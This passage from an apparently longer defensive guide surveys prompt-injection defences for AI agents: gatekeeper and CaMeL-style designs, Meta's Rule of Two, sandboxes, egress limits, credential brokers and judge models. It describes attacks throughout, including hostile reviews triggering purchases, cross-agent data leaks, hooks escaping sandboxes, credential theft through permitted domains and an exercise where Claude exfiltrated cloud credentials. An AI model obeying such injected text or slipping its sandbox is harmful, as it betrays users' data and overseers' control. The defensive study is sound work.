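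The shop could also accidentally break the gatekeeper pattern, for example by letting the user-facing model read the seller-written product titles in the account record. The backend should replace those titles with product numbers. Developers also need to check what they send to the low-privilege model. Brauchler's slides show the application passing it some of the conversation, and the model appears to have a tool for calling third-party plugins. If that conversation included the customer's address, an attacker could use a review to try to send it out through a plugin.

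### Deciding what may cross, and which tools to offer

Masking everything makes an assistant awkward to use. If the customer asks why the recommended coat is better than the blue one, the user-facing model can't answer, because it never received the summary. The backend would have to send the question and the earlier text to the data-facing model.

Brauchler therefore lets numbers, choices from a fixed list, and non-text objects, such as a reference to one coat, pass from untrusted to trusted models. He calls this data-type gating. Willison had made a similar exception in 2023 for text that the quarantined model sorts into fixed categories. In both versions, ordinary code must check the value, because hostile text could also manipulate a model doing the check.

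The restriction works because a value from a short, fixed set can't carry an instruction. A choice among 64 raincoats carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information, less than one character of text usually takes up. An attacker could still cause the wrong coat to be chosen. Brauchler gives the example of a suggested quantity, which an attacker could set too high, so he wants the customer to confirm it. Ordinary code could also reject any quantity above a limit such as five.

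Brauchler also says these lists may include suggested function calls for a trusted model to carry out, which is more questionable. If "buy the coat" is on the list, a hostile review could trigger the purchase just by influencing the choice, without containing any instructions. The lists would be safer if they contained only harmless functions, such as showing another product.

Some applications use the same model for several jobs and change its tools as its input changes, a design Brauchler calls dynamic capability shifting. His slides give an example with three tools, which reboot a server, buy a product and summarise a profile. The model could have all three while its context window contains only the developer's text. Once an ordinary user's message enters the context, the application should remove the reboot tool. Once the context includes text that an attacker might have written, it should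 remove the purchase tool too. The backend must also refuse calls to removed tools, because the model may still output their names. NCC Group considers this a primary security control.

To decide which tools to remove, the software must track where each piece of data came from. Trust tagging does this by attaching a label to every item, such as "public review" or "this customer". The model can then use only the functions permitted to everyone who wrote something in its context window. The labels must stay with the data when the application saves it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant can store a stranger's rule in long-term memory and later read it back as trusted guidance. Tracking sources only within one session would not stop this. If the shopping assistant saved review summaries as notes on the customer's preferences, it would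 need to save the "public review" label with them.

### Trees and state machines

The orchestration tree extends the gatekeeper to applications with many separate jobs. A root model reads the user's message and a list of the application's recently used models, then chooses a "leaf" model to do the work. Each leaf has one purpose, such as reporting the weather or managing an account, and only the functions it needs. If a leaf has several functions, they should all use data with the same level of trust, so a leaf that reads public text shouldn't also be able to edit a customer's profile.

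When the root needs more data to choose a leaf, an intermediate "branch" model can read that data and make the choice. In the shop, an after-sales branch might check an order's status and send the customer to a leaf for returns or one for late deliveries.

Data moves only downwards, from the root to branches and leaves, and from a branch to its own leaves. A leaf can't pass its output to the root, a branch or another leaf, so a hijacked review leaf can't send instructions to the purchase leaf. Someone who hijacks a branch can reach only the leaves below it. The root is the single point of failure because whoever controls it can use every leaf.

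The tree seems to suit a general assistant with many unrelated jobs, though Brauchler doesn't name a typical product for it. It is less suitable when one job depends on another. When the customer says "buy that one", the root has a record that the review leaf ran, but not of which coat it recommended. The backend has to store the product number and pass it to the purchase leaf. Brauchler allows exceptions like this, provided developers check that the source leaf hasn't processed data that is untrusted for the receiving leaf. He warns that they can become a lasting maintenance burden.

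In the state machine pattern, the application is always in one of several modes, each with its own small set of functions. The shop might have modes for browsing, ordering and support. A customer starts in a general conversation, and the application changes mode when it learns what they want. Most modes also have a way back to the start. Brauchler gives three ways to stop a hostile review from moving the customer into the ordering mode and buying something:

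- The software considers only the user's messages when choosing the next mode, and hides all outside data from the model that chooses.
- A review may trigger the change, but the ordering mode starts without any earlier output and does nothing until the user gives a new instruction.
- Each mode has its own orchestration tree.

The closest thing to a single point of failure in this pattern is whatever chooses the next mode, though Brauchler doesn't identify one himself. An attacker who controls that choice can reach any mode that doesn't ask the user for fresh input. Brauchler recommends state machines for products with many related functions and predictable steps, such as IT support agents. State machines can become hard to debug as they grow, and users can get stuck because they don't know which modes exist or why the assistant can't do something it did a minute ago.

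### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers may want a quick way to tell whether they need any of these designs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these within a session. If it needs all three and can't start again with a fresh context window, a person or another reliable check must supervise it.

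Meta illustrates its Rule of Two with an email assistant. A developer can remove the assistant's exposure to untrusted input (A) by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, its access to sensitive data (B) by keeping it away from real data, or its ability to communicate freely (C) by limiting it to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web without private data, then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

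The shopping assistant has all three properties because it reads reviews (A), has access to the customer's address and card (B), and can place orders (C). Removing the purchase tool would not remove C while the chat window still loads outside images, because image requests can send data out. With the gatekeeper, the user-facing model has B and C, and the data-facing model has only A.

Meta credits the Chromium browser's similar policy and Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which he described in June 2025. Brauchler's warning about sensitive data, untrusted data and write access covers nearly the same combination. Meta's C is broader than Willison's external communication because it includes any change of state, such as an unwanted order in the shop, which does harm even if no data leaves.

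Meta's Agents Rule of Two is easy to remember but leaves difficult judgements to the developer. For example, an agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C) is acceptable only if the developer counts everything it could damage as a "sensitive system". Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it gives no test results. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover less serious effects of injection, such as misinformation in a reply.

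### CaMeL and the problem of hostile arguments

Isolating the privileged model, which plans the work, from untrusted text doesn't protect all the data the plan uses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document there. The quarantined model reads the notes, where an attacker has planted a different address, and returns that address. The privileged model never sees the attacker's text, but the document still goes to the attacker.

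The researchers' system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where every value came from. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, before it sees any outside data.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a step needs to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model without tools.
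3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value that the program derives from another one inherits its labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, the policy may allow an email only to a trusted recipient, and otherwise ask the user.

In the example, Bob's address comes from the notes, so the interpreter would not automatically trust it. NCC Group's data-type gating would reject an arbitrary address because it is text rather than a choice from a fixed list. It would accept a choice from the user's contacts, even if the attacker had caused the quarantined model to pick the wrong one.

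Security engineers distinguish control-flow integrity, which means that outside data can't add new actions to the plan, from data-flow security, which means that outside data can't cause misuse of the actions already in the plan, for instance by changing a recipient. Willison's design mainly provides control-flow integrity, and CaMeL's policies are meant to add data-flow security.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which include CaMeL, the dual-LLM proposal and the map-reduce design above. In the simplest, the action-selector, the model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the result. In plan-then-execute, which they trace to a 2024 paper on the AgentDojo benchmark, the model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data. An agent that plans to email today's schedule to the user's boss can't email anyone else, but a hostile calendar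 entry can still change the email's contents. In context-minimisation, the software turns the user's message into, say, a database query, then deletes the message so that it can't affect the final reply.

The paper's guiding principle, which is close to NCC Group's, is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "*impossible* for that input to trigger any consequential actions". The paper compares the designs by argument rather than experiment, but it considers each design's utility and security separately, which NCC Group rarely does. It also makes the useful point that simple patterns are preferable because they are easier to analyse.

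### What the tests of CaMeL found

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo "while maintaining comparable task performance". AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel applications, with attacks planted in the data that agents read. Tests from 2026 support the security claim much better than the performance claim.

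In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. They compared it with an undefended agent, their own CapLite system, and others including Progent, in which the agent's model writes the rules for which tool calls to allow. Each system faced 13,935 attacks.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Average tokens per run |
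| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 2,322 (16.7%) | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 (4.9%) | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 (0.14%) | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Xu and colleagues, who were promoting a competing system, tested CaMeL using its original code and policies. Its security was very good, and 17 of the 20 successful attacks involved the same small model. But CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent and used more than three times as many tokens. The model often failed to write a program that ran, including in 68% of runs with one model.

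In CapLite, code decides which actions to allow. It uses the tool descriptions to identify important values, such as recipients, amounts and product identifiers. The model must list all its planned changes before it reads any outside data, and the code permits a change only if the user's request contains every important value. This would stop a hostile review from causing the assistant to order a coat. It would also prevent the assistant from buying "the coat with the best reviews" without asking, because the product's identifier appears only in the search results. CapLite doesn't protect the final answer, so a false summary could still reach the user.

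CaMeL reduces performance less with more capable models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five commercial models on 112 tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. To get reasonable results, the researchers first had to describe the format of every tool's output, because CaMeL's planning model writes its program without seeing that output.

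On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL. All the remaining successful attacks occurred at the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, a database agent retrieved job applications containing a hostile instruction. A coordinating agent included a summary of them in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the entire request, including the untrusted data, as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules. The orchestration tree's ban on passing data between leaves would prevent this, unless a developer made an exception.

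Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. No attacks succeeded after this change, and performance fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The experiments used CaMeL without its security policies, so they tested whether attackers could add actions to a plan, but not how well the policies protect recipients and other values.

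GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. On that evidence alone, adding CaMeL would reduce performance without improving security. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in large tests. Chang and colleagues also found that nine widely used benchmarks together leave 13% of the possible pairs of attack characteristics untested. When they modified 40 AgentDojo cases, they found successful attacks that the original cases had not revealed.

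CaMeL's approach is harder to apply when tools don't have clear, narrow functions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model has to write a program that handles every likely screen without seeing any of them. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

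Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated branch steering, in which an attacker adds no new instructions but chooses among actions already in the plan. For example, a plan may sensibly include a step that closes any cookie notice. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent will click on it. A policy can't easily prevent this, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen. The shopping assistant would have the same problem if a customer asked it to buy a coat whenever the reviews were good, since a dishonest reviewer could trigger the order.

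*INFUSE* (2026) reports a worse result for agents that use a command line. In tests of five models, each on 200 combinations of attack and task, neither a CaMeL-style control nor Progent clearly reduced successful attacks. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations of the two systems. A likely reason is that a single command-line tool can do almost anything, so a fixed list of tools provides little protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only find and move files. An attacker might still use it to put private files on a public drive.

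### When the separation is worth its cost

NCC Group claims that its patterns have succeeded in real deployments and can prevent entire classes of vulnerability, but it publishes no measurements, such as the number of attacks on applications before and after a redesign. Brauchler says the patterns work "when developers implement them properly", which makes the claim hard to test because anyone can blame a failure on poor implementation. The CaMeL results are good evidence for separating planning from untrusted data, but weaker evidence for NCC Group's three patterns, which don't require software to track every value.

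Implementation mistakes are a concern. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", partly because it adds so much complexity. A developer who later adds a feature may let untrusted text reach the privileged model, which would undo the earlier work. CaMeL needs someone to write and maintain its policies, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them. Even so, a developer can build a basic gatekeeper with one extra model call and some ordinary code. That extra work seems reasonable for an assistant that spends money, because the reviews it reads only need to inform the customer and never need to trigger an order.

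Some products can't keep outside text from influencing what they do. A coding agent has to read a stranger's bug report to decide which files to change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting such an agent see outside code only as a strictly formatted description, for example with method names of at most 30 characters. This would make injections much harder, but the agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. An email assistant faces the same problem when its user says "do what Julia asks in her last message". It can't do the job without acting on the email, but if it does, anyone who can impersonate Julia can give it orders.

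## Permissions, sandboxes, network limits and secrets

Some agents have to act on text from strangers, so their developers should assume that someone will eventually manipulate the model. Developers can limit the damage with deterministic controls, restrictions that ordinary code, the operating system or the network enforces whatever the model outputs. NVIDIA's AI Red Team has published the most detailed advice, with rules for coding agents in January 2026 and a ranked list for agents in general that July. Anthropic has described which of its own controls failed.

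### Whose authority the agent uses

The simplest restriction is on who can use the agent. NVIDIA advises that an agent respond only to explicitly authorised users, and that its permissions match those of the user who calls it. Otherwise an employee could use an agent with broader permissions to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

NCC Group says that checking a user's permissions after the model calls a function tends to "fail open". Every dangerous function needs its own check, and if the developer forgets one, the function runs anyway. For example, a function that deletes user accounts would run even for a user who isn't allowed to delete them.

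In NCC Group's alternative, the model starts with no permissions. The surrounding code attaches the user's session token (the proof of login that the browser normally sends) to each call from the model. The call then goes through the same checks as a click on the website. If the developer forgets the token, the call fails, so the mistake breaks a feature but doesn't give anyone unauthorized access. NCC Group thinks the most reliable route is to send calls through the user's browser to the application's public interface, because an internal shortcut might skip the checks.

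The model shouldn't handle the token or supply any identifier that the application can look up. In the shopping assistant, the model could pass the purchase tool a product number and a quantity, while the backend takes the account number from the customer's login. An attacker who controls the model then can't specify another customer's account.

Session binding prevents an attacker from gaining more permissions than the current user has, but the attacker can still misuse the user's own permissions. If a hostile review makes the assistant order ten coats, session binding won't block the order, because it carries the customer's valid token and customers are allowed to buy coats.

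An agent should have fewer permissions than its user. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, part of a reference design for running agents on company-managed machines, uses a "delegation record" for each job. The record sets the task, tools, duration and type of approval, and the agent gets only the user's permissions that the record covers. A customer who asks for advice would let the agent read reviews but not spend money. However, someone has to write these records, and a carelessly written one could give the agent all the user's permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners also call for strict privilege controls, and advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

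### NVIDIA's rules for coding agents

A coding agent usually runs on a developer's computer with all the developer's permissions. Hostile instructions can reach it through a code repository, a proposed change or a reply from a tool server. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) makes three controls mandatory.

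Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. This makes it much harder for an attacker to open a reverse shell or send stolen files to their own server. NVIDIA recommends allowing connections to a short list of destinations, requiring approval for any others, and setting company-wide bans that individual users can't override. The limit should also cover DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, because a program can leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up.

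Another control is a ban on writing files outside the workspace, the folder that holds the current project. This prevents the attack described earlier, in which an agent edits a start-up file, such as the command-line shell's, and the change runs later, outside the sandbox. Without the ban, an attacker could also change Git's settings to send sensitive data to the wrong server, or plant a tampered copy of Python.

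NVIDIA also bans agents from changing their own configuration files, even inside the workspace. These files can define hooks, which are commands that run at certain moments, such as when the user submits a prompt. They can also contain standing instructions for the model and the commands that start local tool servers. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can write one may be able to escape. A hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the project. The user can't approve an exception and has to edit the files by hand.

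NVIDIA recommends six further controls. One concerns the kernel, the part of the operating system that manages files, memory and hardware for every program.

| Recommended control | Risk it reduces |
| --- | --- |
| Block reads outside the workspace | The attacker explores the computer and finds secrets or other projects |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts, if possible under a separate user account | Hooks, tool servers and file-editing tools run without restrictions |
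| Give the sandbox its own kernel | A kernel flaw gives the attacker the whole computer |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation rules | An old approval lets a new attack through |
| Supply only the secrets that the task needs | A hijacked agent can use every credential on the computer |
| Regularly delete and rebuild the sandbox | Old code, files and credentials accumulate |

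No single list of permissions would suit every project, so NVIDIA sorts actions into four tiers:

1. **Denied.** The company bans access to critical files outside the workspace, and no user can override the ban.
2. **Free.** The agent can read and write within the workspace without asking, except for configuration files.
3. **Allowlisted.** The agent can perform specific outside operations that its job requires, such as reading the key for one code server.
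4. **Case by case.** The sandbox blocks everything else unless the user approves that particular action.

The free tier keeps approval requests rare, so users are more likely to read them. An approval in the last tier should apply only once. If a developer has a good reason to let the agent edit the shell's start-up file and the software saves that approval, an attacker can exploit it later.

NVIDIA doesn't apply this rule consistently. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the manual for NVIDIA's sandbox, describes approvals that permit a destination until someone destroys the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* for managed workspaces is much stricter. Neither the user nor the agent can request a new destination while the agent is running, and only a change to the platform's central list can add one. That seems best for routine jobs with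 predictable needs, but it would frustrate a developer exploring unfamiliar code who doesn't yet know which sites the work needs.

### Why the operating system should enforce the limits

An application can check a command before running it, but can't monitor what the command does once it starts. Suppose a coding agent's list of permitted commands includes `pytest`, which runs a project's tests. The application approves the command, and `pytest` executes a test file from a stranger's proposed change. That file starts another program, which reads the developer's SSH keys (files for logging in to other computers). NVIDIA says attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a restricted one in this way.

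Every program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection. If the operating system applies the rules to the whole sandbox, they cover `pytest`, the test file and every program that either starts. NVIDIA therefore expects operating-system limits to make lists of forbidden commands redundant, although the lists may still help if someone misconfigures the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, and explains why it needs both file and network limits. A hijacked agent could send SSH keys to an attacker if it had no network limits, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and use the network freely. The sandbox also makes the agent more convenient, because it can work inside the limits without asking permission. Anthropic found that permission requests fell by 84% in its own use,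 though this figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

The limits don't protect against code that runs outside them. NVIDIA found that many agents sandbox only the command-line tool, leaving hooks, file editors and local tool servers unrestricted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a related mistake in Claude Code, which used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a hook in those settings that would run as soon as a developer opened the project. Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

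Default settings can also fail open, as NCC Group's forgotten check does. NVIDIA's OpenShell can inspect individual web requests, but by default it logs requests that break the rules and forwards them anyway. It restricts file access with a Linux feature called Landlock, but if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, the sandbox by default starts without those restrictions and logs a serious warning. These defaults make it easier to get an agent working. NVIDIA suggests switching to blocking after checking the request logs, and refusing to start without Landlock wherever a gap would be unacceptable.

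### Shared kernels and virtual machines

Many sandboxes share a kernel with the host, the computer they run on. Coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, so an attacker who hijacks one may be able to exploit a flaw in that kernel and take over the host. A virtual machine (VM), which behaves like a separate computer, has its own kernel.

| Type of isolation | Examples | Kernel | Main drawback |
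| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system sandbox or container | Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux, Docker | Shared with the host | One kernel flaw can expose the host |
| Intermediate layer | gVisor | A separate program stands between the sandbox and the host's kernel | The protection may be weaker than a VM's |
| Virtual machine | Kata Containers, a full VM | Its own | It takes longer to start and is harder to monitor from the host |

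NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation and says that the extra delay is often small compared with the time agents spend waiting for the language model.

Anthropic uses all three types. The claude.ai chat service uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox, partly because most of its users are developers who can judge whether a command is safe. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, uses a VM because its users often can't make that judgment.

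At first, the whole agent ran inside the VM, so Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that talks to the model outside and kept code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the VM. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

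In NVIDIA's reference design, each user gets a company-managed VM. Monitoring software inside the VM lets the company see what happens there, but an attacker with full control of the VM could presumably switch the software off. The design therefore keeps other controls outside the VM. The network boundary still blocks unlisted destinations, and administrators can stop the machine, revoke the user's login and rebuild the VM from a clean image. NVIDIA also says a company can run the service holding its credentials outside the VM, so that controlling the VM doesn't reveal them.

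### Keeping secrets away from the agent

A sandbox doesn't protect the secrets inside it, which often include environment variables inherited from the developer's computer. NVIDIA's testers could get credentials through the chat even with egress control in place.

NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few credentials or none, and adding only what the current task needs. Ideally, they come from a credential broker, a separate service that provides temporary, limited access. For a coding agent that needs to save its work to a repository, a broker could work like this:

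1. The user logs in and starts a task.
2. The broker gives the agent a token that works only for this task and soon expires.
3. The agent sends its request, with the token, to a proxy outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy checks the token, the destination and the action, such as which branch of the code the agent wants to change.
5. If the request is within the limits, the proxy replaces the token with the real credential and forwards the request.
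6. The broker cancels the token when the task ends.

Anthropic uses a proxy like this in the web version of Claude Code. The proxy checks that the agent is saving to the right branch before attaching the GitHub credential. *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar design for GitHub's own agents. The agent runs in one container, a separate proxy holds the tokens for the language model, and a gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers.

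Simpler brokers issue short-lived tokens that the agent can use directly with an outside service. An attacker who steals one may be able to use it anywhere until it expires, but a token that works only through the proxy is useless to someone who can't reach the proxy. Neither design stops a hijacked agent from misusing its access during the task. If the broker lets the agent delete files, the attacker can delete them through the agent without learning the password.

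### NVIDIA's order of priority

In July 2026, NVIDIA listed eight controls "in rough order of importance":

1. Let only specific, authenticated users interact with the agent.
2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox that the agent can't reconfigure.
3. Block outbound connections by default, with exceptions only for what the task requires.
4. Keep secrets out of stored files and the agent's environment, and use a token broker where possible.
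5. Install packages only from validated repositories.
6. Provide only the tools that the job needs.
7. Limit permanent storage, and never let the agent write to a folder whose contents will later run.
8. Use recent models, especially to review other models' actions.

The testers' difficulties support the high ranking of access control and egress control. When they couldn't connect directly to an agent's machine, they had to do everything through conversation, which meant keeping the agent cooperative, getting past filters on its output and restarting sessions when it began to refuse. NVIDIA doesn't say how much time this added, or how much any of the other six controls slowed the testers down, so most of the ranking reflects the team's judgement.

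The July article puts access control first, but the January advice doesn't include it among its nine controls. This is probably because the January advice is about agents on a developer's own computer, while most of the agents in the July article took messages through a company chat service.

An authorised user can also pass on an attack without realising it. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Access control would not have stopped this, and Claude had little reason for suspicion because the instruction came from its own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped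 the attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for phishing. Still, the exercise is a good reason to treat egress and file limits as at least as important as access control for coding agents.

### Tools from outside, and agents that trust each other

An agent may also depend on tools that other people wrote. Microsoft reports that researchers and vendors published 99 catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025, and that the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent framework contained 336 malicious plugins. Some of the plugins were ordinary malware, but an attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when deciding how to use the tool. These instructions can change the agent's behaviour without altering any program file.

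Microsoft therefore wants companies to treat tool descriptions as code. Its advice is to:

- keep an inventory of everything each agent uses, including plugins, tool servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions;
- verify the signature and origin of plugins and tool servers before installing them;
- scan tool registries for hidden instructions;
- pin each tool to a fixed version and watch for changes.

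These checks help establish that a tool is the one the company approved, but they don't make the text it returns safe. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes every malware check and then loads a file containing hostile instructions. Remote tools are a further problem because their owners can change them after a customer has approved them. Monitoring would catch a new description, but might miss a server that changed its behavior and not its description. Anthropic suggests trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first.

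Microsoft warns that when agents delegate tasks to one another, a hijacked agent can claim a role or permission it doesn't have, and the coordinating agent may accept the claim. For high-risk systems, Microsoft recommends giving every agent a cryptographic credential at setup and attaching a verifiable identity to every message. The coordinator should never grant extra permissions based only on a role the sender claims.

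Verified identity wouldn't have prevented the leak of job applicants' details in the CaMeL tests described earlier. The coordinating agent was genuine and its signature would have been valid, but its request included an attacker's text. The receiving agent needs to check both who sent a message and where its contents came from. Anthropic makes a similar point about agents that delegate reading to a helper. If the main agent trusts the helper's summary more than the original page, an attacker can use the helper to make hostile text look more reliable.

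### One coding agent, control by control

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to test a stranger's proposed change, which adds a new package. The package has a hostile installation script, as in the attack Lynch and Harang demonstrated. The developer's computer holds the project's source code, a project file containing a database password, SSH keys, cloud credentials and several other projects. It also has a GitHub token in an environment variable and can reach the company's internal network.

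The table adds the controls one at a time, and assumes that the hostile script runs in every case.

| Control added | Newly out of reach | Still within reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | All of the above, start-up files, the agent's settings and any internet address |
| Access control | Nothing, because the developer started the task | The same |
| Egress limited to GitHub, a package registry and the model's provider | The attacker's own server and the internal network | Every file and credential, and three services that could carry data out |
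| No writes outside the workspace | Start-up files and installed programs | The agent's settings inside the project, and everything the script can read |
| No writes to configuration files | The agent's settings and hooks | The project's code, and everything the script can read |
| No reads outside the workspace | SSH keys, cloud credential files and other projects | The project's code, the database password and the GitHub token |
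| Broker for the GitHub token and database password | The real token and password | The project's code, and whatever the broker lets the agent do |
| Virtual machine | Direct attacks on the host's kernel | Everything inside the VM, and any flaws in the VM software |
| New environment for each task | Leftovers from earlier tasks, and a foothold in later ones | This project's code while the task runs |

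Restricting installation to validated packages might have stopped the attack before it began, but only if the hostile package wasn't among them.

With only NVIDIA's three mandatory controls in place, the script can still read every secret on the computer. Those secrets are safe only if the script can't send them out, and it has three possible ways to do so. NVIDIA says that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls. For an agent that can contact a service where anyone can open an account, limits on reading and a credential broker should probably be mandatory too.

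### What the controls leave open

Outside researchers reported to Anthropic an attack that stole files from Claude Cowork by sending them to a permitted destination. A file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files to Anthropic's file-storage service, where they went to the attacker's account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. EchoLeak had used an approved Microsoft service in much the same way.

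Anthropic now runs a proxy inside the VM that accepts only the session's own token for requests to Anthropic's servers. It also advises developers to treat each permitted domain as giving the agent every function available there. In the coding example, a filter that checks only the domain would let the hostile script use its own GitHub token to upload the source code to the attacker's repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's network filter restricts domains and doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic. NVIDIA's OpenShell can also restrict which program makes a request and which part of a website it uses, if someone writes the rules. Even with those rules, the agent could include a secret in code that it is allowed to save.

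Sandboxes can also fail. GitHub's security model for its agents assumes that the kernel and container software work correctly, and it excludes covert channels (hidden ways of passing information between programs). These assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary product, but OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic says that in its own products, established components such as gVisor have held up, while the software it built around them has failed. This is only one company's experience, but it is a good reason to use well-tested isolation software and keep custom additions small.

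None of these controls can stop a coding agent from writing bad code, because it has to be able to write code in the workspace. A hijacked agent could add a subtle flaw to the project, and the developer might later run that code with full permissions. NVIDIA's January guidance leaves it to the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. For company deployments, NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* requires a person to approve any action that changes another system, such as merging code, but this protects the company only if that person spots the flaw.

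## Guardrails and human approval: what they add and where they stop

Permissions and sandboxes don't stop an agent from misusing the access its job requires. Developers try to prevent this with guardrails, which estimate whether a text or action is hostile, and with human approval, which requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it.

### How guardrails work

An input classifier reads text before the main model does. It is often a small language model trained on both ordinary prompts and known attacks. It gives each text a score, and the application blocks anything above a threshold. In the shop, a classifier could score every review before the assistant reads it. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also block more honest reviews. An output classifier does the same with the model's replies, and the application replaces a flagged reply with a stock refusal.

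A defensive system prompt is easier to add because the developer only writes instructions, such as a rule to treat reviews as information and never as commands. Some versions also rearrange the context window. Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special markers. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model is less likely to lose track of it. NVIDIA's testers encountered defensive system prompts more often than any other attempted mitigation, sometimes paired with a second model as a judge.

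A judge model is an LLM instructed to review another model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. It can use context that a small classifier would miss, such as the customer's request for one coat when the proposed order is for ten.

### Why a judge can fail along with the model it guards

Like the watchdog models described earlier, a judge that reads a hostile review is open to manipulation by it. It therefore helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the agent. The chance that an attack gets past both is

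P(agent obeys the attack) × P(judge approves, given that the agent obeyed).

Suppose the agent obeys 2% of attacks and the judge misses 10% of all attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, 0.2% of attacks would get past both. But if the judge misses half of the attacks that fool the agent, 1% get past both, five times as many.

Different models share weaknesses. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their study, and tried them on other models. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks worked, depending on the model. The study tested models acting as agents, so it doesn't directly measure models used as judges, but it gives a good reason not to multiply two models' failure rates as if they were independent.

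One remedy is to keep hostile text away from the classifier that approves actions. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead without the user's approval. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the classifier doesn't see the contents of files or web pages, so instructions hidden there can't reach it directly. The drawback is that it has less context, so a command to install a package may look routine if it can't see the stranger's message that prompted the command. The attacker's words may also still reach the classifier as part of the command itself.

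### The case for a second line of defence

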